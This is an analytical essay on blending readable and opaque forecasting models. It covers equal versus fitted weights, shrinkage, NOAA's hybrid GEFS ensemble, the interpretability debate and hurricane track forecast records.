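Equal weights can add error that is too small to detect. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated series in which each value depended on the previous two. They combined two models, one using only the latest value and the other using only the value before it. They fitted the models and the weight on half of each sample, then used the other half to test whether the fitted blend beat one with a fixed weight. When the best weight on the first model was 0.25 and the fixed weight was 0.5, the test detected the difference less than half the time with samples smaller than 1,000.

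The test is partly at fault. When the fixed weight was the best one, the test should have produced a false positive 5% of the time, but it almost never did. Frazier and colleagues trace this to the usual assumption that the test statistic is normally distributed, which does not hold for blends produced this way.

Even a well-behaved test would need many cases to detect the benefit of a better weight. Suppose the forecaster already knows the best weight for the models with squared errors of 1.2 and 1. With normal errors, a one-sided test at the 5% level would still need about 1,300 scored cases to have an even chance of showing that this weight beats 0.5. A fitted weight becomes better than 0.5 after about 120. With 500 cases, fitting would help, but the test would usually find no significant difference, so such a finding is weak evidence for equal weights.

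Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the models and the weight together, so that each model is fitted to complement the other. In their example of daily returns on American shares, this removed the puzzle. But a forecaster who buys access to an opaque model can't refit it, and could at most refit the baseline to complement it.

### When averaging is worse than using one model

A plain average can also be worse than one of its own members. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average's squared error is (σs² + σo²)/4. This is lower than the opaque model's σo² only if the baseline's squared error is less than three times as large as the opaque model's. In the running example it is four times as large, so the average is less accurate than the opaque model alone. Correlation between the errors lowers this limit from three to 1.7 when ρ = 0.5 and to 1.1 when ρ = 0.9. The same limits apply in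 reverse when the opaque model is less accurate than the baseline.

Qian and colleagues argue that much of the puzzle comes from confusing two tasks. Sometimes a blend can beat every model in it, and the forecaster should look for the best mix. At other times one model already contains everything useful, and the forecaster can at best match it, without knowing which one it is. In one of their examples, the first model has the right form and the second always predicts the historical average. Even with unlimited data, the plain average of the two remains less accurate than the first model. The same happens in the running example when ρ = 0.5: the opaque model alone has a squared error of 1, and the plain average has 1.75.

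Fixed weights need not be equal. Since the added error from a wrong weight depends on its squared distance from w*, a forecaster choosing between weights of 0.5 and 0.8 needs to know only whether w* is above or below 0.65. If the two models' errors are unrelated, w* is above 0.65 when the baseline's squared error is more than about 1.9 times the opaque model's. A forecaster can often tell whether it is from a record too short to estimate w* precisely.

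The 80/20 blends of British temperature forecasts relied on a coarse judgement of this kind. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also tried a three-way blend, with 50% of the weight on the Met Office model, 30% on the European physics model and 20% on the European machine-learning system. This blend did better than the two-model blends, especially from day two to day five.

An average keeps any bias that its members share, whatever the weights, so the models may still need correcting when the weights are fixed. In a separate test with a 50/50 split, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used forecasts from October 2024 to correct a Met Office global model and the machine-learning system at each site. The correction made the blend more accurate over the following three months. A record too short for fitting w may therefore still be long enough to correct the models.

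### NOAA's hybrid ensemble

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent body of the American weather service, has pooled a trusted and an opaque system in equal parts since December 2025. The trusted half, the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), runs a physics-based model 31 times from slightly different starting conditions. The opaque half, AIGEFS, produces 31 forecasts from the same starting conditions using versions of GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind that NOAA trained further on its own data. The hybrid, HGEFS, weights all 62 forecasts equally, so its average is a blend with w = 0.5.

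In *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (2025), Wang, Cui and colleagues report that the hybrid beat both of its halves across all major atmospheric fields, including temperature and wind near the ground. It had a smaller error in the average forecast, a better score for the whole range of forecasts, and a closer match between the spread of the members and the size of the errors. The hybrid also improved hurricane tracks, but its forecasts of hurricane strength were worse than those of GEFS alone. In its launch announcement, carried in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), NOAA is slightly more cautious, claiming an advantage on "most major verification metrics".

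These results are good evidence for pooling but weak evidence on whether the split should be equal, because they compare the hybrid only with its two halves, not with other splits. Doubling the number of members also reduces error by itself. For a well-calibrated ensemble, going from 31 to 62 members lowers the expected squared error of the average by about 1.6%, even if the new members come from the same model.

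Equal weights are at least reasonable here, because the halves seem close in overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe AIGEFS as comparable to GEFS. *Understanding Similarities and Differences...* (2025), a preprint on machine-learning and physics-based ensembles, finds similar errors in GEFS and an experimental GraphCast ensemble over the United States, though from only two starting dates. However, NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that AIGEFS provides an extra day of useful forecasts. If the halves' errors are unrelated and their squared errors are within 20% of each other, the best possible weighting would improve on the equal split by less than 1%.

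The equal split does harm in forecasting hurricane strength, where the two halves differ in accuracy. If their errors were uncorrelated, the AI half would need more than three times the squared error of GEFS to make the hybrid worse than GEFS alone. But both halves start from the same conditions and may well err in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.9, a squared error about 11% higher than that of GEFS is enough. A single weight for every variable can't account for such differences.

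An outside test found a similar problem with wind power. *Using Ensemble AI Models to Better Predict Ramping Events* (Collier, 2026), a presentation from a forecasting firm, used the ensembles to predict the combined output of 140 wind farms in Minnesota and Iowa over 50 days in autumn 2025. It focused on ramps, when output changes by at least 15% of capacity within six hours. The hybrid had the largest average error during ramps, about 19%, while GEFS's error fell to about 15% two days ahead. Collier concludes that the AI members diluted GEFS's skill and recommends weights that depend on the weather.

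Dilution can't be the whole explanation. The average of two forecasts never has a larger mean absolute error than the worse of the two, so equal weighting alone could not have made the hybrid less accurate than both of its components. Collier calibrated each system separately, which may explain the rest of the gap. Another of Collier's tests provides clearer evidence. It gave each ensemble a 30% weight alongside a blend of twelve physics-based forecasts. Adding GEFS cut the average error during ramps by 3.3 percentage points, while adding AIGEFS raised it by 2.3 points.

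### Shrinking toward equality, or toward zero

A forecaster can also start at equal weights and move away from them as the record grows:

w = 0.5 + n/(n + K) × (fitted weight − 0.5), where K = M/(τ²V)

Here τ is the standard deviation, around 0.5, that the forecaster expects for the best weight w* before seeing the record. With τ = 0.2, the forecaster is about 95% sure that w* lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The formula is the sceptic's formula from credibility theory with a different starting point. The table shows how much the expected squared error exceeds the lowest achievable, given a record of 20 cases with unrelated errors.

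| Method | Squared errors 1.2 and 1 | Squared errors 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.005 | 0.450 |
| Fitted weight | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| Shrunk toward 0.5, τ = 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Shrunk toward 0.5, τ = 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.101 |

With τ = 0.2, shrinking removes about 40% of the extra error from fitting when the models are similar and adds almost none when they are not. It doesn't beat the better of equal and fitted weights in either case, but it lets a forecaster who doesn't know which case applies avoid the large extra error of 0.45. Near the break-even point, shrinking beats both. With squared errors of 1.5 and 1 and a record of 24 cases, equal and fitted weights each add 0.025 to the squared error, while shrinking with τ = 0.2 adds about 0.017.

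Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed shrinkage of this kind in 1990. In 2019 Diebold and Minchul Shin added a first step that drops some models, so that only the remaining models' weights shrink toward equality. Qian and colleagues reach a similar compromise by including the plain average as a candidate alongside the individual models and the fitted blends, then using an algorithm that shifts weight toward whichever candidate has predicted best.

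A forecaster who shrinks the weight toward 0.5 assumes the models are about equally good until there is evidence otherwise. That is reasonable if both have passed the same tests on clean data, as NOAA's two ensembles have. It is harder to justify for a new opaque model that nobody has screened, for one whose training data may have contained the test answers, or for conditions the record does not cover. In those cases the sceptic's starting point of zero is safer. The choice matters most early. If K = 4 and the fitted weight is 0.8, a forecaster who starts from 0.5 reaches 0.65 after four cases, and one who starts from zero reaches 0.4. After 36 cases the weights are 0.77 and 0.72.

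Starting from zero weight also gives up accuracy if the opaque model is good. Suppose the opaque model in the running example has no record, and its errors are unrelated to the baseline's whether or not it fails in the new conditions. If it is as good as supposed, an equal split has an expected squared error of 1.25, compared with 4 for the baseline alone. If it fails and its typical error rises to 10, the equal split's expected squared error is 26, and the baseline's is still 4. The equal split therefore has the lower expected squared error overall as long as the chance of such a failure is below about one in nine. For an opaque model in unfamiliar conditions, the forecaster has to judge how likely that failure is.

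## The case for keeping the simple model in charge

A bank that cannot judge how likely its opaque model is to fail in new conditions can avoid the question by setting w to 0, so that the readable model makes every decision. The opaque model then serves as a benchmark. If it scores much better on the same data, the readable model is missing something, and the bank's analysts can look for it.

There are three arguments for keeping the simple model in charge. The first is that opaque models are usually only slightly more accurate, so ignoring them sacrifices little accuracy. The second is that people can find and correct the mistakes of a model they can read. The third is that a simple model depends on fewer features of the world, so fewer changes can make it fail. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an opaque model might be far more accurate and still be impossible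 to repair.

### How large the accuracy gap is

The statistician David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that "the improvements attributed to the more advanced and recent developments are small". He took ten classification datasets at random from a large collection of published comparisons. For each dataset, he compared the error rates of always guessing the most common class, a linear method from the 1930s that separates classes with a straight boundary, and the best method anyone had reported. On a dataset of vehicle outlines, the error rates were 75%, 21.6% and 14.5%, so the linear method achieved 88% of the best method's improvement over guessing. Across the ten datasets, it achieved between 85% and 100%.

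Hand's explanation is that inputs overlap. Suppose each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and of 0.5 with every other input. The share of the outcome's variance left unexplained by d inputs is then

1 − 0.25d / (1 + 0.5(d − 1))

The first input explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8 percentage points and the third adds 4. All the inputs after the first, no matter how many, can add at most 25 points in total.

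The percentages may understate how much the gap matters to someone affected by each mistake. On an image-segmentation dataset, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement, but its error rate was 8.3%, almost six times the best method's 1.4%. Hand credits this point to a colleague, Willi Sauerbrei. However, the best method was chosen in hindsight from many attempts, which exaggerates the gap a little.

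Rudin (2018) makes a similar claim in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* about structured data, which are tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous arrests. She reports that when her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms run on the same data differed by at most 1%. She also compares COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, with three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, so the comparison reveals little about what a complex learned model could do.

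Opaque models are sometimes much more accurate than simple ones. In *Hybrid Predictive Models*, Wang and Lin (2021) compared three opaque methods with a range of readable ones on four datasets. On three of them, the best opaque method beat the best small set of rules or decision tree by about two percentage points or less. On the fourth, which recorded whether drivers accepted a coupon, the best opaque method was right 77.4% of the time and the best readable one 67.8%. Another opaque method scored only 70.3% on the coupon data, so the size of the gap depends on which opaque method the forecaster tries.

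### Hundreds of life outcomes

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tested the argument on a much larger scale in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (October 2026). They used a survey that has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. From more than 15,000 variables recorded between birth and age nine, they predicted 484 outcomes at age fifteen, including school suspensions, household income and how often the child ate breakfast. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, selected the best one by cross-validation, and then scored it on families whose data had not been used in the selection.

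The benchmark was a regression on a single variable, the one most strongly correlated with the outcome in the training data. The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Median R² of the winning model | 0.03 |
| Median gain in R² over the one-variable benchmark | 0.01 |
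| Median R² among the most predictable tenth of outcomes | 0.35 |
| Median gain among that tenth | 0.06 |
| Share of outcomes on which the benchmark did better | 31% |

The benchmark was one of the candidates, so whenever it did better than the chosen model, cross-validation had picked the wrong one. With about 2,100 families, the data were often too noisy to show which model was best. A forecaster with a similar amount of data would face the same problem.

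Most of these outcomes were barely predictable, so no model could be far ahead on them. The most predictable tenth is therefore the fairer test, and there the gain was modest but real. Cantrell and colleagues also warn against reading much into the few outcomes with large gains. For height at fifteen, the winning model had an R² of 0.62, while the benchmark, which used only the child's sex, had 0.33. When the researchers added height percentile at age nine, the two-variable regression also reached 0.62, so the gap was due to a crude benchmark and not to any subtle pattern found by the complex model.

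The study may understate what flexible methods can do, because they tend to gain more from larger datasets and the researchers did not test newer ones, such as networks pretrained on many different tables. It may also overstate how well they would do in use, because the researchers trained and tested on the same cohort at the same ages. A model in use has to predict later cohorts, which is harder.

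Even when the opaque model is only slightly more accurate than the baseline, ignoring it can add more error than the gap between them. Suppose the baseline's squared error is 1.05, the opaque model's is 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The baseline is 5% worse than the opaque model. But Bates and Granger's formula gives the opaque model a weight of w = 0.62, and that blend has a squared error of 0.97, so the baseline is about 8% worse than the best blend. On accuracy alone, a near tie is a reason to average the two models. Setting w to 0 is justified only if being able to read the model has some further advantage.

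The argument also applies only to some kinds of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into such networks. No readable model comes close to a large language model at translation or answering questions. In hurricane forecasting, the simple model CLIPER5 had a typical three-day error in 2025 more than four times that of DeepMind's average forecast, and the physics-based models that do better than CLIPER5 are not simple.

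Text classification also shows that a model can be readable without being trustworthy. One of Wang and Lin's rules classifies an online review as useful if it contains "wouldnt" and "ever" but not "left". Nobody could predict when that rule will stop working, even though it is easy to follow.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Rudin's main argument for readable models is that people can repair them. In the power-grid project, reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated. Fixing these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models at the end were small. A comparison on a fixed dataset misses this benefit because it ends before anyone uses the results to correct the data or the assumptions.

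Readable models also make it easier to see what a prediction leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already covers it. Simple models with few inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake about 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a form with three.

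People can notice that an opaque model is wrong without being able to find out why. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality estimates from a company's proprietary model, which rated dangerous air as good. People were finding ash on their cars, so they could tell something was wrong, but Rudin points out that outsiders will never learn why the model failed. She doesn't think a second model that explains the first would solve this. If the explanation matches the opaque model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

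Rudin writes that she has yet to find "a high-stakes application where a fully black box model is necessary". She suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. The ban would not apply where the opaque model is more accurate, so its main effect would be to make the seller prove that it is. A milder version would require anyone selling an opaque model to report how well readable ones do. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes high stakes from low, noting that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as online advertising.

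All this assumes that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used two inputs for some participants and eight for others, and half of each group saw its weights while the other half saw only its output. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

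People who saw the two-input formula with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the shortage of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

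The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from showing the weights almost disappeared. This remedy does not require a readable model, because a program can flag unusual inputs without using any information about the model that will process them.

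The experiments tested whether showing people a formula helps. The hidden model was just as simple as the visible one, so the experiments did not test whether a simple model is easier to correct than a neural network. The participants were also untrained, had little at stake and judged one apartment at a time.

Rudin's argument mostly concerns a different task, in which an auditor has days to examine the whole model before anyone uses it. An auditor who read "$350,000 per bathroom" could ask how the model would price an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and add a limit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves note that a regulator, a data scientist fixing a model and a manager making a decision may need different things from the model.

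The best-known success of this kind comes from medicine, where researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, a readable set of rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but some of them would have died if a hospital had used the rule to send them home. The researchers decided not to use the most accurate model, a neural network trained on the same data, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned similar ones that nobody could see.

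Experts can be careless too. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use tools that show how a model works, including one for models that are readable by design. Many trusted the tools' output too much, and few could describe it accurately. People can audit a readable model, but they still have to do it properly.

### Dependence on fewer things

Hand also argues that simple models hold up better over time. They capture the broad pattern in the data, which he expects to last longer than the finer detail a complex model adds. He tested this on a British bank's records of two-year personal loans from the 1990s, fitting the linear method and a decision tree to a sample of the first 5,000 customers and then applying both to later ones, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer.

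That was also about when the bank could first have used either model. It had to wait two years to learn whether the first 5,000 customers would repay, and by then it was considering roughly its 40,000th applicant. The tree did have an advantage, but mostly before the bank could have used it. A test on customers randomly withheld from the first 5,000 would not have revealed this.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the broadest version of the argument. He holds that complex algorithms do best in stable worlds with plenty of data, such as chess, while simple rules often do as well or better where the future may not resemble the past. One of his examples is the failure of Google Flu Trends. Another is a 2008 study by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim, which compared two ways of predicting which customers would buy again. One was a rule of thumb managers used, which treated customers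 as lost if they had bought nothing for a set number of months. The other was a standard statistical model. For a clothing retailer, the rule was right about 83% of the customers and the model about 75%. For an airline the figures were 77% and 74%, and for an online music shop the two methods tied.

The reason is the same one that favours fixed weights over fitted ones, which is that estimates from limited data are noisy. It is stronger when conditions change, because then only recent data are relevant, however long the full record is. The examples make it plausible that opaque models fail first when conditions change, but they don't test this, because neither involves an opaque model in the modern sense. Hand's more complex model, for instance, was a single decision tree, which researchers now count as readable.

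A model with fewer inputs is not always safer. Suppose each input has an independent 2% chance a year of losing its meaning, perhaps because an agency changes how it records the data. A model with three inputs then has a 6% chance of at least one failure a year, and a model with 130 has a 93% chance. But if the inputs in each model share the weight equally, each failure does about 43 times less damage in the larger one. If failures are as likely to push a prediction up as down, the larger model's expected squared damage is also about 43 times lower. Hand quotes Bruce Hoadley, a credit-scoring expert, whose advice was "don't make any variable dominant."

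Someone can check the simple model's three inputs every month, which is hardly practical with the opaque model's 130. Spreading the weight across many inputs also gives little protection when they fail together, as they often do, since a recession can change the meaning of dozens of inputs at once.

### Models that the record cannot tell apart

Even a long record may fit several models that behave differently in new conditions. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020, and one of their illustrations was a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − γ, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and γ is the share of patients who recover each day. Suppose cases are growing by about 10% a day. Two versions of the model fit equally well:

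| | β | γ | Days infectious | Infections per patient at the start | Population eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.5 | 58% |
| Version B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 94% |

In the early weeks both versions make almost the same predictions and earn the same score, so any method that bases weights on past performance weights them equally, even though they later diverge greatly.

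D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained several to detect eye disease in photographs, changing only the random numbers used to start the training. The networks were about equally accurate on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more on photographs from a new type. If a hospital had chosen the network with the best test score, its accuracy with a new type of camera would have been almost a matter of chance.

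The epidemic model is underspecified even though it has only two parameters, so simplicity does not prevent underspecification. But its parameters have a medical meaning, so a doctor who knows that patients stay infectious for about five days can reject version B without waiting for more cases. Nobody can use medical knowledge this way to choose between two networks that differ in millions of uninterpretable parameters.

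A hospital can test an opaque model on photographs from a new camera without understanding the network, but only if someone thinks to test for that change. Underspecification therefore supports readable models most strongly when the relevant changes are hard to foresee or to reproduce in a test.

### Letting rules answer the easy cases

Some researchers look for a compromise in which a readable model handles most cases and an opaque one handles the rest. A gate decides which model answers:

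w = 0 if one of the rules covers the case, and w = 1 otherwise

Wang and Lin start with a finished opaque model and need only its predictions. Their algorithm searches for a small set of rules, balancing few errors overall, few conditions for people to read, and a large share of cases covered. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) let the user set the minimum share in advance. Their method then searches for the best list of rules that meets it. They also tried choosing the rules first and then training the opaque model to concentrate on the remaining cases.

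The table gives one example from each of four datasets.

| Prediction | Cases answered by rules | Accuracy of the hybrid | Accuracy of the opaque model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Wang and Lin) | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Juvenile delinquency (Wang and Lin) | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Employment in Texas (Ferry and colleagues) | 70.1% | 74.0% | about the same |
| Reoffending in Florida (Ferry and colleagues) | 42.7% | 68.1% | slightly lower |

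All of the lost accuracy in the first row comes from the cases that the rules took over. Dividing the overall loss of 0.6 percentage points by the 71.6% of people the rules handled gives a loss of about 0.8 points in that group, or eight extra mistakes per thousand people. In the last row, the hybrid was more accurate than the opaque model alone, and Ferry and colleagues saw this repeatedly on the reoffending data when they chose the rules first. They suggest that the rules kept the opaque model from fitting noise.

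The compromise sometimes reduces accuracy. On the coupon data and on records of police stops in New York, accuracy fell steadily as the rules handled more cases. The compromise may also be unnecessary. When Wang and Lin predicted cardiovascular disease, two of their hybrids did worse than a linear model with 19 coefficients, which a doctor could read for every patient.

High coverage can also overstate how far the simple model is in charge. Both income rules identify people who earn less than $50,000, so every prediction of a high income comes from the opaque model. If a lender approved only applicants with a predicted high income, the rules could explain many refusals but no approvals. The rules classify the easy cases and leave the difficult ones, where an explanation would often be most useful, to the opaque model. Ferry and colleagues suggest that auditors certify the rules once and that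 a panel of experts regularly check the opaque model's decisions. Those checks would cost less if the opaque model made fewer decisions.

These gates give less protection when conditions change. A rule for people over 30 with no previous offences covers everyone who fits that description, however unusual they are in other ways. Any new kind of case that fits no rule goes to the opaque model, which has no record on such cases. A forecaster worried mainly about how the opaque model behaves in unfamiliar conditions would want nearly the opposite gate, which uses the opaque model where it has a long record and the trusted baseline elsewhere.

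## The case for relying on the more accurate model, understood or not

A forecaster who sets w to 1 follows the opaque model completely, reasoning that its record is the best evidence of its reliability. On this view, keeping a less accurate baseline in the blend for reassurance makes forecasts worse. Suppose the errors in the running example have a correlation of 0.5, so the baseline adds no information. The opaque model alone has a squared error of 1, and giving the baseline 30% of the weight raises it to 1.27. This increase in average error occurs even if the opaque model never fails.

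### Judging models by their results

The best-known argument for this view is in Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. One culture of statisticians assumes a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression, and draws conclusions from the fitted parameters. The other treats the inside as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts outcomes well on held-out cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture. He argued that when their models predicted badly, their conclusions were about the models rather than about nature.

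One of Breiman's examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. A logistic regression, which doctors could read, predicted the wrong outcome for 17.4% of patients. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and is very hard to read, was wrong for 12.3%. The measurements that mattered most also differed between the two models, and Breiman trusted the forest's ranking because it predicted better. The forest was right about only eight more patients, which is weak evidence for preferring its account of the disease. But the regression was wrong about 27 patients, and predicting that everyone would survive would have been wrong about 32, so there was little reason to trust its coefficients either.

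A model's opacity and accuracy may also have the same cause. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI weather models find patterns "in very subtle ways that a person could not extract on their own." If so, a forecaster who uses only models that people can follow loses those patterns.

In a comment published with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, for example when estimating the effect of a policy nobody has tried. Held-out cases come from the same conditions as the rest of the data, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of how a model will do in new ones.

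Process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, provides a more general argument for relying on results. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so people can rely on their eyesight without knowing any optics. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow, and called this computational reliabilism. For them, evidence that a simulation is reliable includes its past successes, checks of the code and of its output against measurements, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, and the judgement of experts.

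Some of that evidence is missing for a neural network. Programmers can check whether a physics model solves its equations correctly, but a trained network has no intended equations to check it against. Durán and Formanek's argument therefore fits global physics models, the trusted baselines of weather forecasting, better than it fits the opaque models that compete with them.

The main objection to reliabilism is the generality problem. Any forecast belongs to many classes at once. A forecast of where a hurricane will be in five days is one of DeepMind's forecasts, one of its five-day forecasts, and one of its five-day forecasts for slow-moving Atlantic storms. The model may be reliable in one of these classes and unreliable in another, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which class to use. A reliabilist can reply that the forecaster should use the narrowest class with enough past cases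 to measure reliability. This rule is sensible and close to what hierarchical stacking does with types of storm. But it doesn't help with a new kind of case, because the narrowest class with enough past cases is then a broad one, and those cases may not resemble the new one.

### Testing whether the baseline adds anything

Even someone who judges models purely by results has to check that the less accurate model is useless, since a worse model with different errors can still improve a blend. One forecast encompasses another if the second adds nothing once the first is known. Yock Chong and David Hendry introduced a test for this in 1986. For each past case, the forecaster calculates

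- the opaque model's error, which is the outcome minus its prediction
- the gap, which is the baseline's prediction minus the opaque model's

and fits a straight line to the errors against the gaps. If the baseline predicted 60, the opaque model 50 and the outcome was 52, the error is 2 and the gap is 10. If the slope is zero, the baseline's disagreements reveal nothing about the opaque model's mistakes.

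The slope estimates 1 − w, so this is the sceptic's regression from credibility theory with the two models swapped. The sceptic uses only the baseline until there is evidence that w is above 0, while a supporter of the opaque model uses only that model until there is evidence that w is below 1. Suppose the baseline has a squared error of 1.2, the opaque model has a squared error of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best w is 0.72, but with ten cases its standard error is about 0.46. Neither test would usually find enough evidence to change the starting choice, so the sceptic and the supporter would keep using different models despite having the same record.

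For unbiased models, the slope is zero at the threshold correlation from the first section, which is 0.5 in the running example. Above that correlation, a forecaster who doesn't trust negative weights should drop the baseline. A high error correlation can justify relying on one model because the two models share most of their mistakes, and where they differ, the baseline is usually the one that is wrong.

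It often makes sense to drop the baseline even when the correlation is slightly below the threshold. With ρ = 0.4, the baseline's best weight is 0.06, and including it lowers the squared error by only 1.2%. By the break-even formula for fitted weights, estimating that weight from fewer than about 84 cases would do more harm than good. The encompassing test would need about 230 cases to have a 50% chance of detecting the baseline's contribution. A forecaster who drops the baseline after an inconclusive test may lose some accuracy, but only a little in a case like this.

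However, the test measures only what the baseline contributed during the record. Suppose ρ is 0.5, so the baseline normally adds nothing, but the opaque model occasionally fails and then has a typical error of 10, unrelated to the baseline's. Keeping 30% of the weight on the baseline raises the expected squared error by 0.27 in ordinary cases and lowers it by about 51 in each failure, so it helps overall if the opaque model fails more than about once in 190 forecasts. At that rate, a record of 100 independent cases has a 59% chance of containing no failures, and the test would then show no benefit from the baseline.

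### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasting has one of the best public records of how an opaque model compares with trusted ones. Cangialosi and colleagues compared all the forecasts for 2025 on the same cases, and the table gives the average track errors in nautical miles. The corrected consensus (HCCA) is the weighted blend that forecasters used for Isaias.

| Ocean and range | Forecasts | DeepMind average | Official forecast | Corrected consensus |
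|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 |
| Atlantic, 4 days | 78 | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 57.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 4 days | 66 | 56.7 | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 87.3 | 111.9 | 121.3 |

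The DeepMind model's error was 18% lower than the official forecast's at three days in the Atlantic and 22% lower at five days in the eastern Pacific. It was slightly higher at five days in the Atlantic, where the corrected consensus did best. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones, because the model was not yet available. It therefore covers only eleven named storms in the Atlantic, not all of which lasted long enough to test a five-day forecast.

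In 2025 the forecasters had DeepMind's output, every other model's output, and their own experience. At most ranges, the weight they gave to the other sources made their track errors larger than if they had copied DeepMind. This is the best evidence in the hurricane record for setting w to 1. The other models may still have been useful, because a different blend might have beaten DeepMind, and the forecasters were not aiming only at accuracy.

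They also want each forecast to be close to the previous one, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that moves back and forth every six hours. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) describes how DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, initially jumped around far more than the official ones. The DeepMind model's errors for that storm were still much lower than anyone else's. Mean squared error doesn't measure steadiness, so the most accurate model can still be harder to use.

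Lowry also reports Franklin's preliminary figures for 2026, which run to 6 September. DeepMind had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and its five-day error was up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. Most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had only ten named storms all year, and its one hurricane, Isaias, came in October, after these figures end. A second season makes luck a less likely explanation, but it adds little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes.

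DeepMind has a smaller advantage in forecasting a storm's strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, its three-day forecasts and the official ones both missed the maximum wind speed by an average of 14.6 knots. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind missed by 12.9 knots and the official forecast by 10.5, and a physics-based model designed for hurricanes was the most accurate at five days. In 2026, Lowry reports, DeepMind was about as accurate as the official forecast on strength, but the corrected consensus was more accurate. Someone who followed DeepMind on everything because of its track record would have lost accuracy on strength.

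Other AI models show a wider gap between track and strength forecasts. The European centre's AI model beat its physics-based counterpart on tracks in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls it "a total flop" on strength, with no skill at all. In August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that cut the strength error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single-run version, and forecasters rely more on the ensemble. During Isaias, the European and American AI ensembles came second to DeepMind's on track and well ahead of the physics-based ensembles, according to the HurriLab analysis that Lowry relays. This evidence supports choosing a model by its measured accuracy on a particular task rather than preferring machine learning over physics in general.

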